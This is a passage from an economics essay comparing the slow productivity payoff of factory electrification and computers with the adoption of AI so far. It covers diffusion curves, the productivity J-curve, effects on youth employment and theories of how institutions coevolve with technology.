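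David (1990), in *The dynamo and the computer*, blames the early disappointment partly on a failure of imagination, because managers thought of the motor as a replacement for the steam engine and kept factories designed around steam. Devine judges them less harshly because they already had the shafts, understood the shafts' problems, and could use a motor to improve the system by replacing only its power source.

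Records of individual factories give a more direct test. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified increased their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not, and additional machinery and power explained little of the gain. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. This last comparison is less reliable because it compares different mills, and the fully electric ones may have differed in other ways.

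Damron also examined the causes of delay. Outside the textile industry, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those farther away, but factories 30 to 70 km away had no advantage over more distant ones. After 1915, new cotton mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, while many older mills kept the engines they had already paid for. Of the 19 mills that opened after 1919 without electricity, three had moved into an existing factory and five were in towns with no electrified mill. The evidence on finance is harder to interpret. Corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than individual owners, but the gap fell to 3 points among firms in the same industry with the same amount of capital.

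A gain of 10% per mill is much too small to explain the boom of the 1920s. Gains were larger in some other industries, but David and Wright think a change in the labour market also contributed. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept their workers for longer, just as the new factories made reliable workers more valuable. Damron cites earlier estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing *total factor productivity* (output relative to labour and capital combined).

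### Why each sector waits for the others

Economists have tried to generalise from this history with the theory of general-purpose technologies. In this theory, an improvement in the technology makes it more profitable for other industries to innovate, and their innovations enlarge the market for the technology. For example, a better motor gives a toolmaker a reason to redesign its lathes, and the new lathes bring the motor company more customers. But each company pays the whole cost of its own innovation and receives only part of the benefit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1995) that if the companies deal with each other only as buyers and sellers, innovation on both sides will be "too little, too late".

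A small example shows why they wait. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $6 million to develop, and a lathe designed for it would cost a toolmaker the same. If both companies go ahead, each earns $10 million. If only one does, it earns $2 million and so loses $4 million overall. A company that gives the other a probability *p* of going ahead expects to earn, in millions,

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

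This is more than its cost of 6 only if *p* is above one half. If both companies put *p* below one half, neither invests, although both would have profited if both had invested. The problem gets worse as more sectors are involved. If a project depends on a toolmaker, a utility and a builder, and each is independently 80% likely to do its part, the chance that all three will is 51%.

Some electricity companies found ways around this. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers, install them free of charge, and have its own engineers work out how best to use them. The Southern Power Company invested in the cotton mills that it hoped would buy its electricity. In both cases the supplier took on some of the risk that the customer would have borne in an ordinary sale.

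Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models how general-purpose technologies affect the whole economy. In the model, each new technology draws resources into complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or falls until enough of them exist, after which growth speeds up. The theory explains why a delay is likely but doesn't predict its length for a new technology. It is also easy to apply too widely. David and Wright note that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies range from waterwheels to lasers, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

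### The diffusion curve

Forecasters often represent the spread of a technology with a *logistic curve*. If *F* is the share of possible users who have adopted it, the rate of adoption is

d*F*/d*t* = *bF*(1 − *F*)

where *b* is a constant that sets the speed. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest at 50%, and slow again at the end because few people are left to adopt. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

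*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which half have adopted.

The logarithm of the odds, *F*/(1 − *F*), rises by *b* every year. The odds are 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/*b* years, or about 4.39/*b*. If *b* is 0.3 a year, that is about 15 years. Devine's horsepower figures for electric motors in American factories between 1899 and 1929 imply an average *b* of about 0.14, which gives 31 years.

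The curve describes a finished diffusion much better than it predicts one that has just begun. A forecaster in 1900 who had only the figures for 1889 and 1899 would have calculated a *b* of 0.29 and expected electric motors to provide 90% of drive power by about 1917. The actual share was 53% in 1919 and 86% in 1939. The forecaster would also have had to assume the ceiling, which is 100% here but unknown for most new technologies.

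One way to relax this assumption is to let the ceiling move. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, use the equation

d*y*/d*t* = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*)

in which *y* is the development of one technology, *r* is its growth rate and *u* is a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. Growth can then level off and start again, as it might for electric motors when a power line reaches a new district. Their model is theoretical, and when they add investment it can produce chaotic booms and busts, so it doesn't make the date of any particular change easier to predict.

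It is also hard to infer the cause of an S-shaped adoption curve from its shape. The curve can appear when users copy one another, or when they have different requirements and the technology steadily gets better or cheaper. The hospitals that each wait for a certain accuracy before using scan-reading software are an example of the second case.

Diffusion curves don't show how extensively each adopter uses a technology, which is their most serious omission for forecasts of transformation. A mill counts as an adopter in Damron's data whether it redesigned its whole production line or connected one motor to an old shaft. About 29% of the factories with electricity also still used steam or water, and these were the ones with no clear gain in output per worker. A diffusion curve can therefore be near its ceiling before most of the redesign, and most of the economic effect, has happened.

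### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work also distorts productivity statistics. A company that trains its staff, writes new procedures and reorganises its departments is making an *intangible investment*, which has lasting value but leaves no physical asset. National accounts treat much of this spending as an ordinary cost. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (discussed in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that general-purpose technologies need unusually large investments of this kind. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and grows too fast later, forming a J-shaped curve.

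In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the way everyone works. Their work is worth as much as the goods they would have made, but statisticians do not count it. In year 4 they go back to making goods. The new methods are an asset worth 20 units and add 5 units a year to output.

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
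|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by almost 17%, while true output per worker never falls and rises by only 5%. Even that 5% is the return on an asset that the workers spent two years building, rather than a free gain in efficiency.

The general accounting has the same two errors. Let *g* with a subscript stand for the growth rate of measured output *Y*, unmeasured investment *I* or the stock of unmeasured capital *U*. If measured labour and capital stay constant, then for small changes

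measured productivity growth = true productivity growth − *i*(*g*_I − *g*_Y) + *a*·*g*_U

where *i* is the share of unmeasured investment in true output, and *a* is the percentage by which output rises when unmeasured capital rises by 1%. Early on, unmeasured investment grows much faster than ordinary output, so the first correction dominates and the official figure is too low. Later the investment levels off or falls while the capital it created is at work, and the official figure is too high.

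The J-curve makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. If the ten workers in the example had spent two years on a scheme that failed, measured productivity would have fallen by the same amount in years 2 and 3, then only returned to its original level of 1.00 in year 4. A fall in productivity is therefore consistent with a coming boom, but it is evidence for one only if there are other signs that the investment is working.

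### The computer productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972, but by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, when computers were spreading through offices.

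Economists had three main explanations: the statistics missed much of the benefit, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the benefits would come after a long and expensive transition. Daniel Sichel supported the second by calculating that computer hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy. David, who preferred the third explanation, replied that this could explain why computers had not raised growth but not why growth had collapsed. David and Wright argued that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories in 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed.

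The J-curve supports David's explanation and adds part of the first one, since companies that installed computers also had to retrain staff and reorganise records, and much of that work went uncounted. But it can't explain the whole slowdown. Productivity growth had already fallen in the 1970s, and in 1979 computers still provided only 0.56% of the services of American business equipment, too little for the unmeasured investment around them to have had a large effect. In the published version of their paper (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official statistics understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates, much less than the slowdown economists were trying to explain.

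David, who described himself as a cautious optimist, expected growth to recover if companies and governments coordinated new technology with training and reorganisation. American productivity growth rose in the second half of the 1990s and stayed high until about 2004, then slowed again even though computers and the internet continued to spread. Near the end of the boom, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) wrote in *General Purpose Technologies* that the continuing fall in computer prices was a reason for optimism. They also found that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era than in the era of electrification, which they date from 1894 to 1930. Both technologies were therefore slow to raise productivity, but the booms that followed differed in size and length. David and Wright had warned against expecting a closer similarity, because the path of a technology depends on future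 business and policy decisions.

### Shorter lags

Later adopters have often moved faster than the pioneers. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan passed through its age of steam quickly and kept pace with the United States in factory electrification from the mid-1920s. David and Wright explain that a follower can import a technology that already works and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. The same thing happened within the United States. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77% of their power from utilities, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

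The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies of the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Some of this shortening could be an artefact, because such a dataset can include a recent invention only if it has already spread to a fair number of countries. But lags plausibly did shorten, because later inventions could use power lines, telephone networks and trade routes established for earlier ones.

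A shorter lag in adoption does not guarantee an equally early or large effect. Britain caught up quickly in using electric power, but total factor productivity in its factories grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in American factories during the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain's old apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement.

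### Slow institutions or an immature technology?

Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, argues that electrification was often delayed because motors did not yet suit the task, rather than because the world around them changed slowly. He studied urban transport, printing and papermaking, identified when engineers found a workable electric solution to each problem, and compared adoption before and after. The long lags came from the technical difficulty of each application. Once a solution existed, electrification was generally rapid, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users were slow to learn about motors or adapt to them.

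Parts of Devine's history support him. The alternating-current motor, which came onto the market in 1892, was cheaper, lighter and simpler than the direct-current motor, but engineers could not vary its speed without harming its performance, and many machine tools of the time needed several speeds. The motor became suitable for more factories partly because manufacturers moved to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speed. Devine could not tell whether the motors caused that change or resulted from it. In such a case, it is unclear whether the technology or its users still had to change.

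Goldfarb's explanation, technical difficulty, fits Damron's cotton mills less well. An all-electric mill opened in neighbouring South Carolina in 1894, so the main technical problems of driving a cotton mill with electricity had been solved by then. Eleven years later, only 5% of North Carolina's mills used electricity, and after that new mills adopted it sooner than old ones. Technical difficulty can explain why printers electrified before papermakers, but existing equipment and access to power explain more of the differences among cotton mills.

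The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Goldfarb is right, a long period of little effect can end abruptly when engineers solve the remaining problem in a particular use, and forecasters can infer little from past lags about how long the rest of the diffusion will take. If old equipment and missing infrastructure are the main cause of delay, the delay continues after the technology works, and forecasters can estimate its length from the age of existing plants, the rate at which new firms enter and the time needed to build a grid.

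## How AI's adoption and measured effects compare so far

Governments and economists track the spread of AI much more closely than anyone tracked unit drive, but they count different things: the people and firms that use it, the working hours in which people use it, and the jobs that employers have redesigned around it. Their figures range from more than half of American adults to a few per cent of working hours.

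### Four measures of use

Adoption figures are highest for individuals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 54.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) outside work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 45% of employed people in the same survey said they used it for their job that quarter. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company that supplies developers with training data made by human experts, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The share who used AI for work in the previous week was slightly lower, at nearly 40%, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who follows the same survey.

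The Census Bureau found that 24% of American firms with employees were using AI in October 2026. Some of the growth in this figure comes from a broader survey question. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and 10% of firms said yes. The next month, it asked about AI used in any business function, and 17% said yes.

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers used AI in late 2025. Some of the gap exists because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to adopt AI. Workers also use chatbots without help from their employers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danes in 11 occupations and found that about 40% had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, though only 7% used one daily.

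The French figure for firms is much higher, at 67%, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026 (Genre and Parpais, *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, 2026). The survey excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees and counts those that are only experimenting with AI, so the higher figure doesn't show that France is ahead of the United States.

Figures for working hours are far lower. In late 2024, American workers used generative AI during 1% to 5% of all working hours, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The share has since risen, and in science occupations it reached 10.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Workers estimated that generative AI saved them 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick,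 Blandin and Deming, 2026). These estimates may be inaccurate because people are not always good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

No official series counts redesigned work, so the evidence comes from surveys of how people and firms use AI. In the French survey, 74% of the firms with AI used it mainly for support functions such as sales and administration, and 14% used it mainly in production. Among information and communication firms, however, 55% used it mainly in production or research. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers actively promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. Some of the new tasks consisted of checking what the chatbot had written.

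Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes American adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. If employers had rebuilt a job around AI, most people in that job would presumably be using it. It is still usual for some people in a job to use AI while others with very similar work do not.

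### AI and earlier technologies at the same age

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with three earlier technologies by counting years from the first usable product:

| Technology | First usable product | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | Employed adults who use it for their job | 45% after 7 years |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | Employed people who used it at work | 42% after 6 years |
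| Personal computer | First mass-market models, 1977 | Employed people who used a computer at work | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Electricity | Niagara power line, 1896 | Electric motors' share of factory power | 10% after 8 years |

On this comparison, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than the computer. But the result depends on the starting date, and this comparison starts with GPT-2, a research model that hardly anyone used at work. If we count instead from ChatGPT in November 2022 and the IBM PC in 1981, AI reached 45% of workers after three and a half years, while computers reached 25% after three. Bick and colleagues also count from the first mass-market product. Using data from 2024, they found that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, and faster than either the PC or the internet when they included use at home. AI had an advantage because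 most people already owned a device that could run it.

The electricity figure is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, so it measures how much of the work the technology did, while the other three rows measure how many people used the technology at all. The closest AI equivalent is the share of working hours in which people used AI, which was at most 5% in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. AI has therefore reached people as fast as the internet did, but its share of the work so far looks more like that of electricity in its early years.

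Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) that the adoption of generative AI has so far been completely ordinary. Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, he describes adoption as a social process in which people first hear about a tool and then learn to use it. Hype encourages people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain, and they drop it if it doesn't help them. Vinsel also told an audience of historians in November that AI is already known to be useful in their research.

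The French survey fits Vinsel's description. Among firms without AI, 49% said they had not identified a use for it, while only 9% mentioned cost. But his account would also fit a technology that later transformed society, because people learned about electricity and computers in the same way. It explains who adopts a technology and when, but is much less useful for predicting how large the effects will be. It also applies best where people choose their own tools. When managers impose a tool, as Vinsel acknowledges, they make the decision to adopt it.

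### Fewer young recruits

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen in *exposed* occupations, those whose tasks AI could do or help with. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a decline in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group.

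Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore below the level it would have reached by keeping pace, by

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in July 2025. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and it was flat or rising where they mostly use AI as an aid.

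The gap shrinks after accounting for education. In the main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced this gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same control reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, or AI may be affecting graduate work first, and this control can't distinguish between these explanations. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive evidence and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

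Humlum and Vestergaard could test for a cause more directly because they knew who had adopted AI. They linked answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among people who did not adopt from the change among people who did:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

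Chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

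That last result is evidence against the simplest explanation of the American gap, that firms adopt AI and stop hiring. But AI could still have contributed to the gap. Workers at firms that did not encourage chatbots often used them anyway, which narrowed the difference in AI use between the two groups of firms. Firms might also hire less because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they have adopted it yet. And the Danish records end in 2024, before the American gap reached its present size and before companies widely used AI agents.

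More recently, *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined hiring on permanent contracts in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 was 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 7.5% lower in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But terminations of permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Existing employees stayed longer, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

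In both France and the United States, hiring has changed, while existing staff have mostly kept their jobs. A generally slow labour market would produce part of this pattern, since young people depend on vacancies more than anyone else. It would not so easily explain why the American gap kept growing until mid-2026, or why the gap appears where AI automates tasks but not where it assists with them. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the studies do not show how much. Similarly, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concluded in June that too little time had passed, and firms had adopted too little AI, for studies to determine the total effect on employment.

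### Jobs in old firms and new firms

A study of existing jobs can miss work that AI creates elsewhere. Esposito and Zhang argue that technology reduces employment at established firms before new firms create replacement jobs, and that the losses appear in statistics sooner than the gains. Their employer, micro1, sells a kind of work that AI has created, so it has an interest in this argument.

The historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs. Jobs at new firms also lasted better than those firms' reputation suggests. After five years, each year's new firms together still had about 80% as many jobs as they started with.

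These figures show that new firms matter, but not that computers were the reason, since any group of firms that cannot gain members tends to shrink. A better test compares industries by how many automation patents applied to their occupations. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to such patents had lost jobs in older firms equal to an extra 5% of their 1978 employment. This early loss is well established, with a standard error under 2 points. By 1998 the extra loss in older firms had grown to about 9%, and newer firms in those industries appeared to have made up about 6 points of it. Both 1998 estimates are imprecise, and the evidence for a recovery is only suggestive because the standard error for newer firms, about 7 points, is larger than the estimate itself.

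Esposito and Zhang then use a model to ask how large a dip AI should cause. In simplified form, the hours that firms hire to make their products are

*H* = *ℓQ*

where *ℓ* is the human work needed per unit and *Q* is the number of units sold. Cheaper AI reduces *ℓ* as soon as a firm uses it to automate tasks. It also makes products cheaper, so firms can eventually sell more, but they need time to find customers and add capacity. In the model, the output *q* of an existing product moves towards its new profitable level *q*\* at the rate

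d*q*/d*t* = *λ*(*q*\* − *q*)

With *λ* at 0.2 a year, a product closes half the gap in about three and a half years. Cheaper AI also encourages people to start new products, which need their own staff.

If AI's computing efficiency rises by 50% overnight, firms immediately save 4.75% of all hired hours but can't yet sell more. Extra work on developing new products adds back 0.17 percentage points, so hours fall by 4.58% and take about three years to recover. If the same gain arrives along an S-shaped curve over seven years, each small saving comes after firms have already expanded in response to the earlier ones. Hours then never fall by more than 0.23%, and they recover after just under seven years. Fifteen years after the start, hours in both cases are 0.32% higher than they would have been without the gain.

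The speed of a change can therefore matter more for jobs than its size, at least for a while. The exact numbers are less reliable, because Esposito and Zhang chose the 50% gain for the experiment rather than estimating it from data on AI. If people respond more strongly to higher incomes by working less, hours are still about 0.5% below normal after 15 years. The model also includes only one gain. If AI kept improving quickly, firms might have to absorb a new saving before they had expanded in response to the last one, which could keep delaying the recovery.

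### Fast change in software

Programming has changed much faster than these averages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, to another programming language. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). A rewrite is a favourable case for AI, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do.

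Surveys of working hours are a poor way to measure work done by AI agents. Someone who spends 11 days supervising agents would report 11 days of work with AI, no matter how many months of work the agents saved. If agents increasingly work alone, the share of working hours in which people use AI could level off while AI's share of output keeps rising.

Revenue doesn't have that problem, and it has grown much faster than reported time savings. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web. Customers would hardly pay this much for tools they had tried only once. Together the two companies were taking in about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of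 the size of the American economy, though some of that money came from abroad. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from the tools, however. Both companies also made operating losses that quarter, so current prices may not last, and a customer who is happy to experiment at today's price might not redesign a business around it.

Any broad productivity gain would eventually have to appear in official statistics, but one of the reported size would be hard to see. Reported time savings grew by 0.54% of working hours between early 2025 and early 2026. If workers had turned every saved minute into output as valuable as the rest of their work, this would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth over the year. That would matter a great deal if it lasted for a decade, but in a single year it is easy to confuse with the business cycle. If the productivity J-curve applies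 to AI, official figures will also understate productivity at this stage. Firms' own reports are mixed. In France, 31% of generative AI users said they had already seen productivity gains, and 60% of firms using or planning to use AI expected a positive effect within three years.

### Delayed effect or no effect?

Esposito and Zhang studied job losses and gains in 72 American industries from late 2022 to early 2026. On average, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of their industry's 2019 employment, no faster than in the previous three years. New workplaces added more jobs than these workplaces lost. The losses were 1.1 percentage points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, with a standard error of 1.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 points smaller to 4.8 points larger. New workplaces did not add more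 jobs in more exposed industries than in others.

This null result is hard to reconcile with a sudden gain of the size in the model, because a 4.6% fall in hired hours would have shown up in total employment. If the gain spreads over seven years, the model predicts a dip of only 0.23%, which is far too small for these statistics to detect. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment, so their result can't show whether the effect is delayed or absent.

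The dip was too small to see in total employment, so a recovery would not be visible there either. More detailed data, such as figures on hiring within firms, could separate the two explanations. If economists repeated the Danish study with records from 2026 and 2027, a delayed effect should appear as weaker recruitment of young people at firms that have built AI into their work. If those firms still recruited young people at the same rate as their competitors, AI would be a less likely cause of the decline.

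New firms offer another way to test whether AI creates work with a delay. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that people were starting between 10% and 20% more firms in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. So far the increase has appeared in registrations and similar records, but not in payrolls. If the work is delayed, many of these firms should hire their first employees over the next few years, and new workplaces in exposed industries should begin to add more jobs than new workplaces elsewhere. If the founders keep working alone, or the firms close, the extra registrations will have created few paid jobs.

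Payroll statistics could mislead in the meantime, because they leave out founders and most contractors. In the model, if work in new activities takes one to three years to show up on payrolls, a true dip of 0.23% would look like a dip of 0.6% to 1%. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls gained a net 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't show whether AI contributed to the increase.

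Productivity should differ most between firms that have redesigned their work and firms that have only added a chatbot. Genre and Parpais found more reported gains in the French sectors that had moved AI into production and research, but those sectors also handle more information, which makes AI easier to use. Following the same firms before and after a redesign, as Damron did with cotton mills, would be more convincing. The prediction of a delayed effect also needs a deadline, because otherwise a missing effect can always be explained as late. If the seven-year path began with ChatGPT, about 95% of the efficiency gain will have arrived by the start of 2030. If AI does a large share of the work in many firms by then, and those firms still produce no more per hour than similar firms without it, the case for a delayed effect would be weak.

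## How technology and institutions change each other

Parliaments, courts, trade unions and city planners, like firms, change in response to a new technology. Their responses also change the technology itself, including how people are allowed to use it and what engineers build next. A forecast that treats institutions only as a cause of delay leaves out these effects.

### Four accounts of mutual influence

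The standard example of social construction is the bicycle. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s because they were fast and risky, while many other people thought them dangerous because they could throw riders over the handlebars. Makers tried many designs to suit these groups. John Dunlop intended his air-filled tyre of 1888 to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. The low "safety" bicycle with air-filled tyres then suited nearly everyone, and most of the other designs disappeared. A forecaster who accepts this account should find out which groups want different things from a product while several designs are still competing. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected that the account neglects people who never get a say in the design,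 and what happens to society after one design becomes standard.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that as a technology ages, people have less influence over it and it has more influence over them, because more trained staff, expensive plants and investors come to depend on it. He called this *technological momentum*. During the First World War, for example, the German chemical company BASF built huge plants to make nitrogen compounds at high pressure. After the war, its engineers looked for other ways to use their skills and equipment, including making petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable, and in 1933 IG Farben, the company into which BASF had merged, accepted a guaranteed price from the Nazi government. Hughes's account suggests watching how many jobs and how much capital depend on a system, because these make it hard to redirect.

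The economist Carlota Perez studies clusters of technologies that arrive about every half century. Investors rush into the new industries while laws and institutions still suit the old ones. In her account, this mismatch ends only after a financial crash and a period of reform. American mass production had its boom in the 1920s and its crash in 1929. Unemployment insurance, union rights and government-backed mortgages followed, giving more households the steady income and credit to buy cars and houses. A forecaster who follows Perez would pay more attention to financial crises and how legislatures respond to them than to new products. But her pattern rests on only five cases since 1771, and it is unclear where AI belongs in it. Perez regards AI as a late part of the information revolution that began in 1971. If AI is the start of a sixth cluster instead, its main crash and reforms are still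 to come.

An essay on AI from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses a related idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, the "double movement", in which markets expand and society then responds by trying to restore stability. This idea also does not specify when the response will come.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that competition limits how freely societies can choose. If a country refuses a technology or institution that brings military or economic advantage, rivals that adopt it can conquer the country, outgrow it or frighten it into copying them. For two centuries, Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact and let their weapons fall far behind. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and a new system of government. Dafoe thinks social constructionists can be right about a single factory or decade while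 determinists are right about the whole world over centuries.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition among states makes them fear attack or coercion. On this view, a forecaster should ask what a country or company would lose by not adopting a technology. Competition is a poor guide to features that don't affect who wins, such as the side of the road on which people drive. It also works slowly, so it is more useful for forecasts over a century than over a few years.

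### British machines, wages and the Factory Acts

Machines began to replace hand spinning in Britain in the 1770s, but most workers waited decades for much higher pay. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009). Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the condition of English workers.

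Allen's explanation is mostly about capital. New machines made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th. Factory owners saved much of this income and invested it. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output. In his model, growth therefore produced inequality, which in turn funded further growth.

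Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Allen's method should have given a rise in output per worker of 39%, and newer data give 38%. The estimates for wages vary far more:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein, quoted by Allen | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
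| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest estimates. His main objection is that Allen used the wrong kind of real wage to work out how much of national income went to workers. Labour's share is

*wL*/*pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

where *w* is the average wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* total output and *p* the price of that output. The calculation therefore needs wages relative to the price of what Britain produced, and Allen had only wages relative to the price of what workers bought. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, while food and rent did not. Measured against the price of output, wages rose by 65.3% between 1780 and 1850, and output per worker rose by 54.3%. Labour's share must then have grown by a factor of

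1.653/1.543 ≈ 1.07

Allen estimates that this share fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60.2%. Profits grew from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

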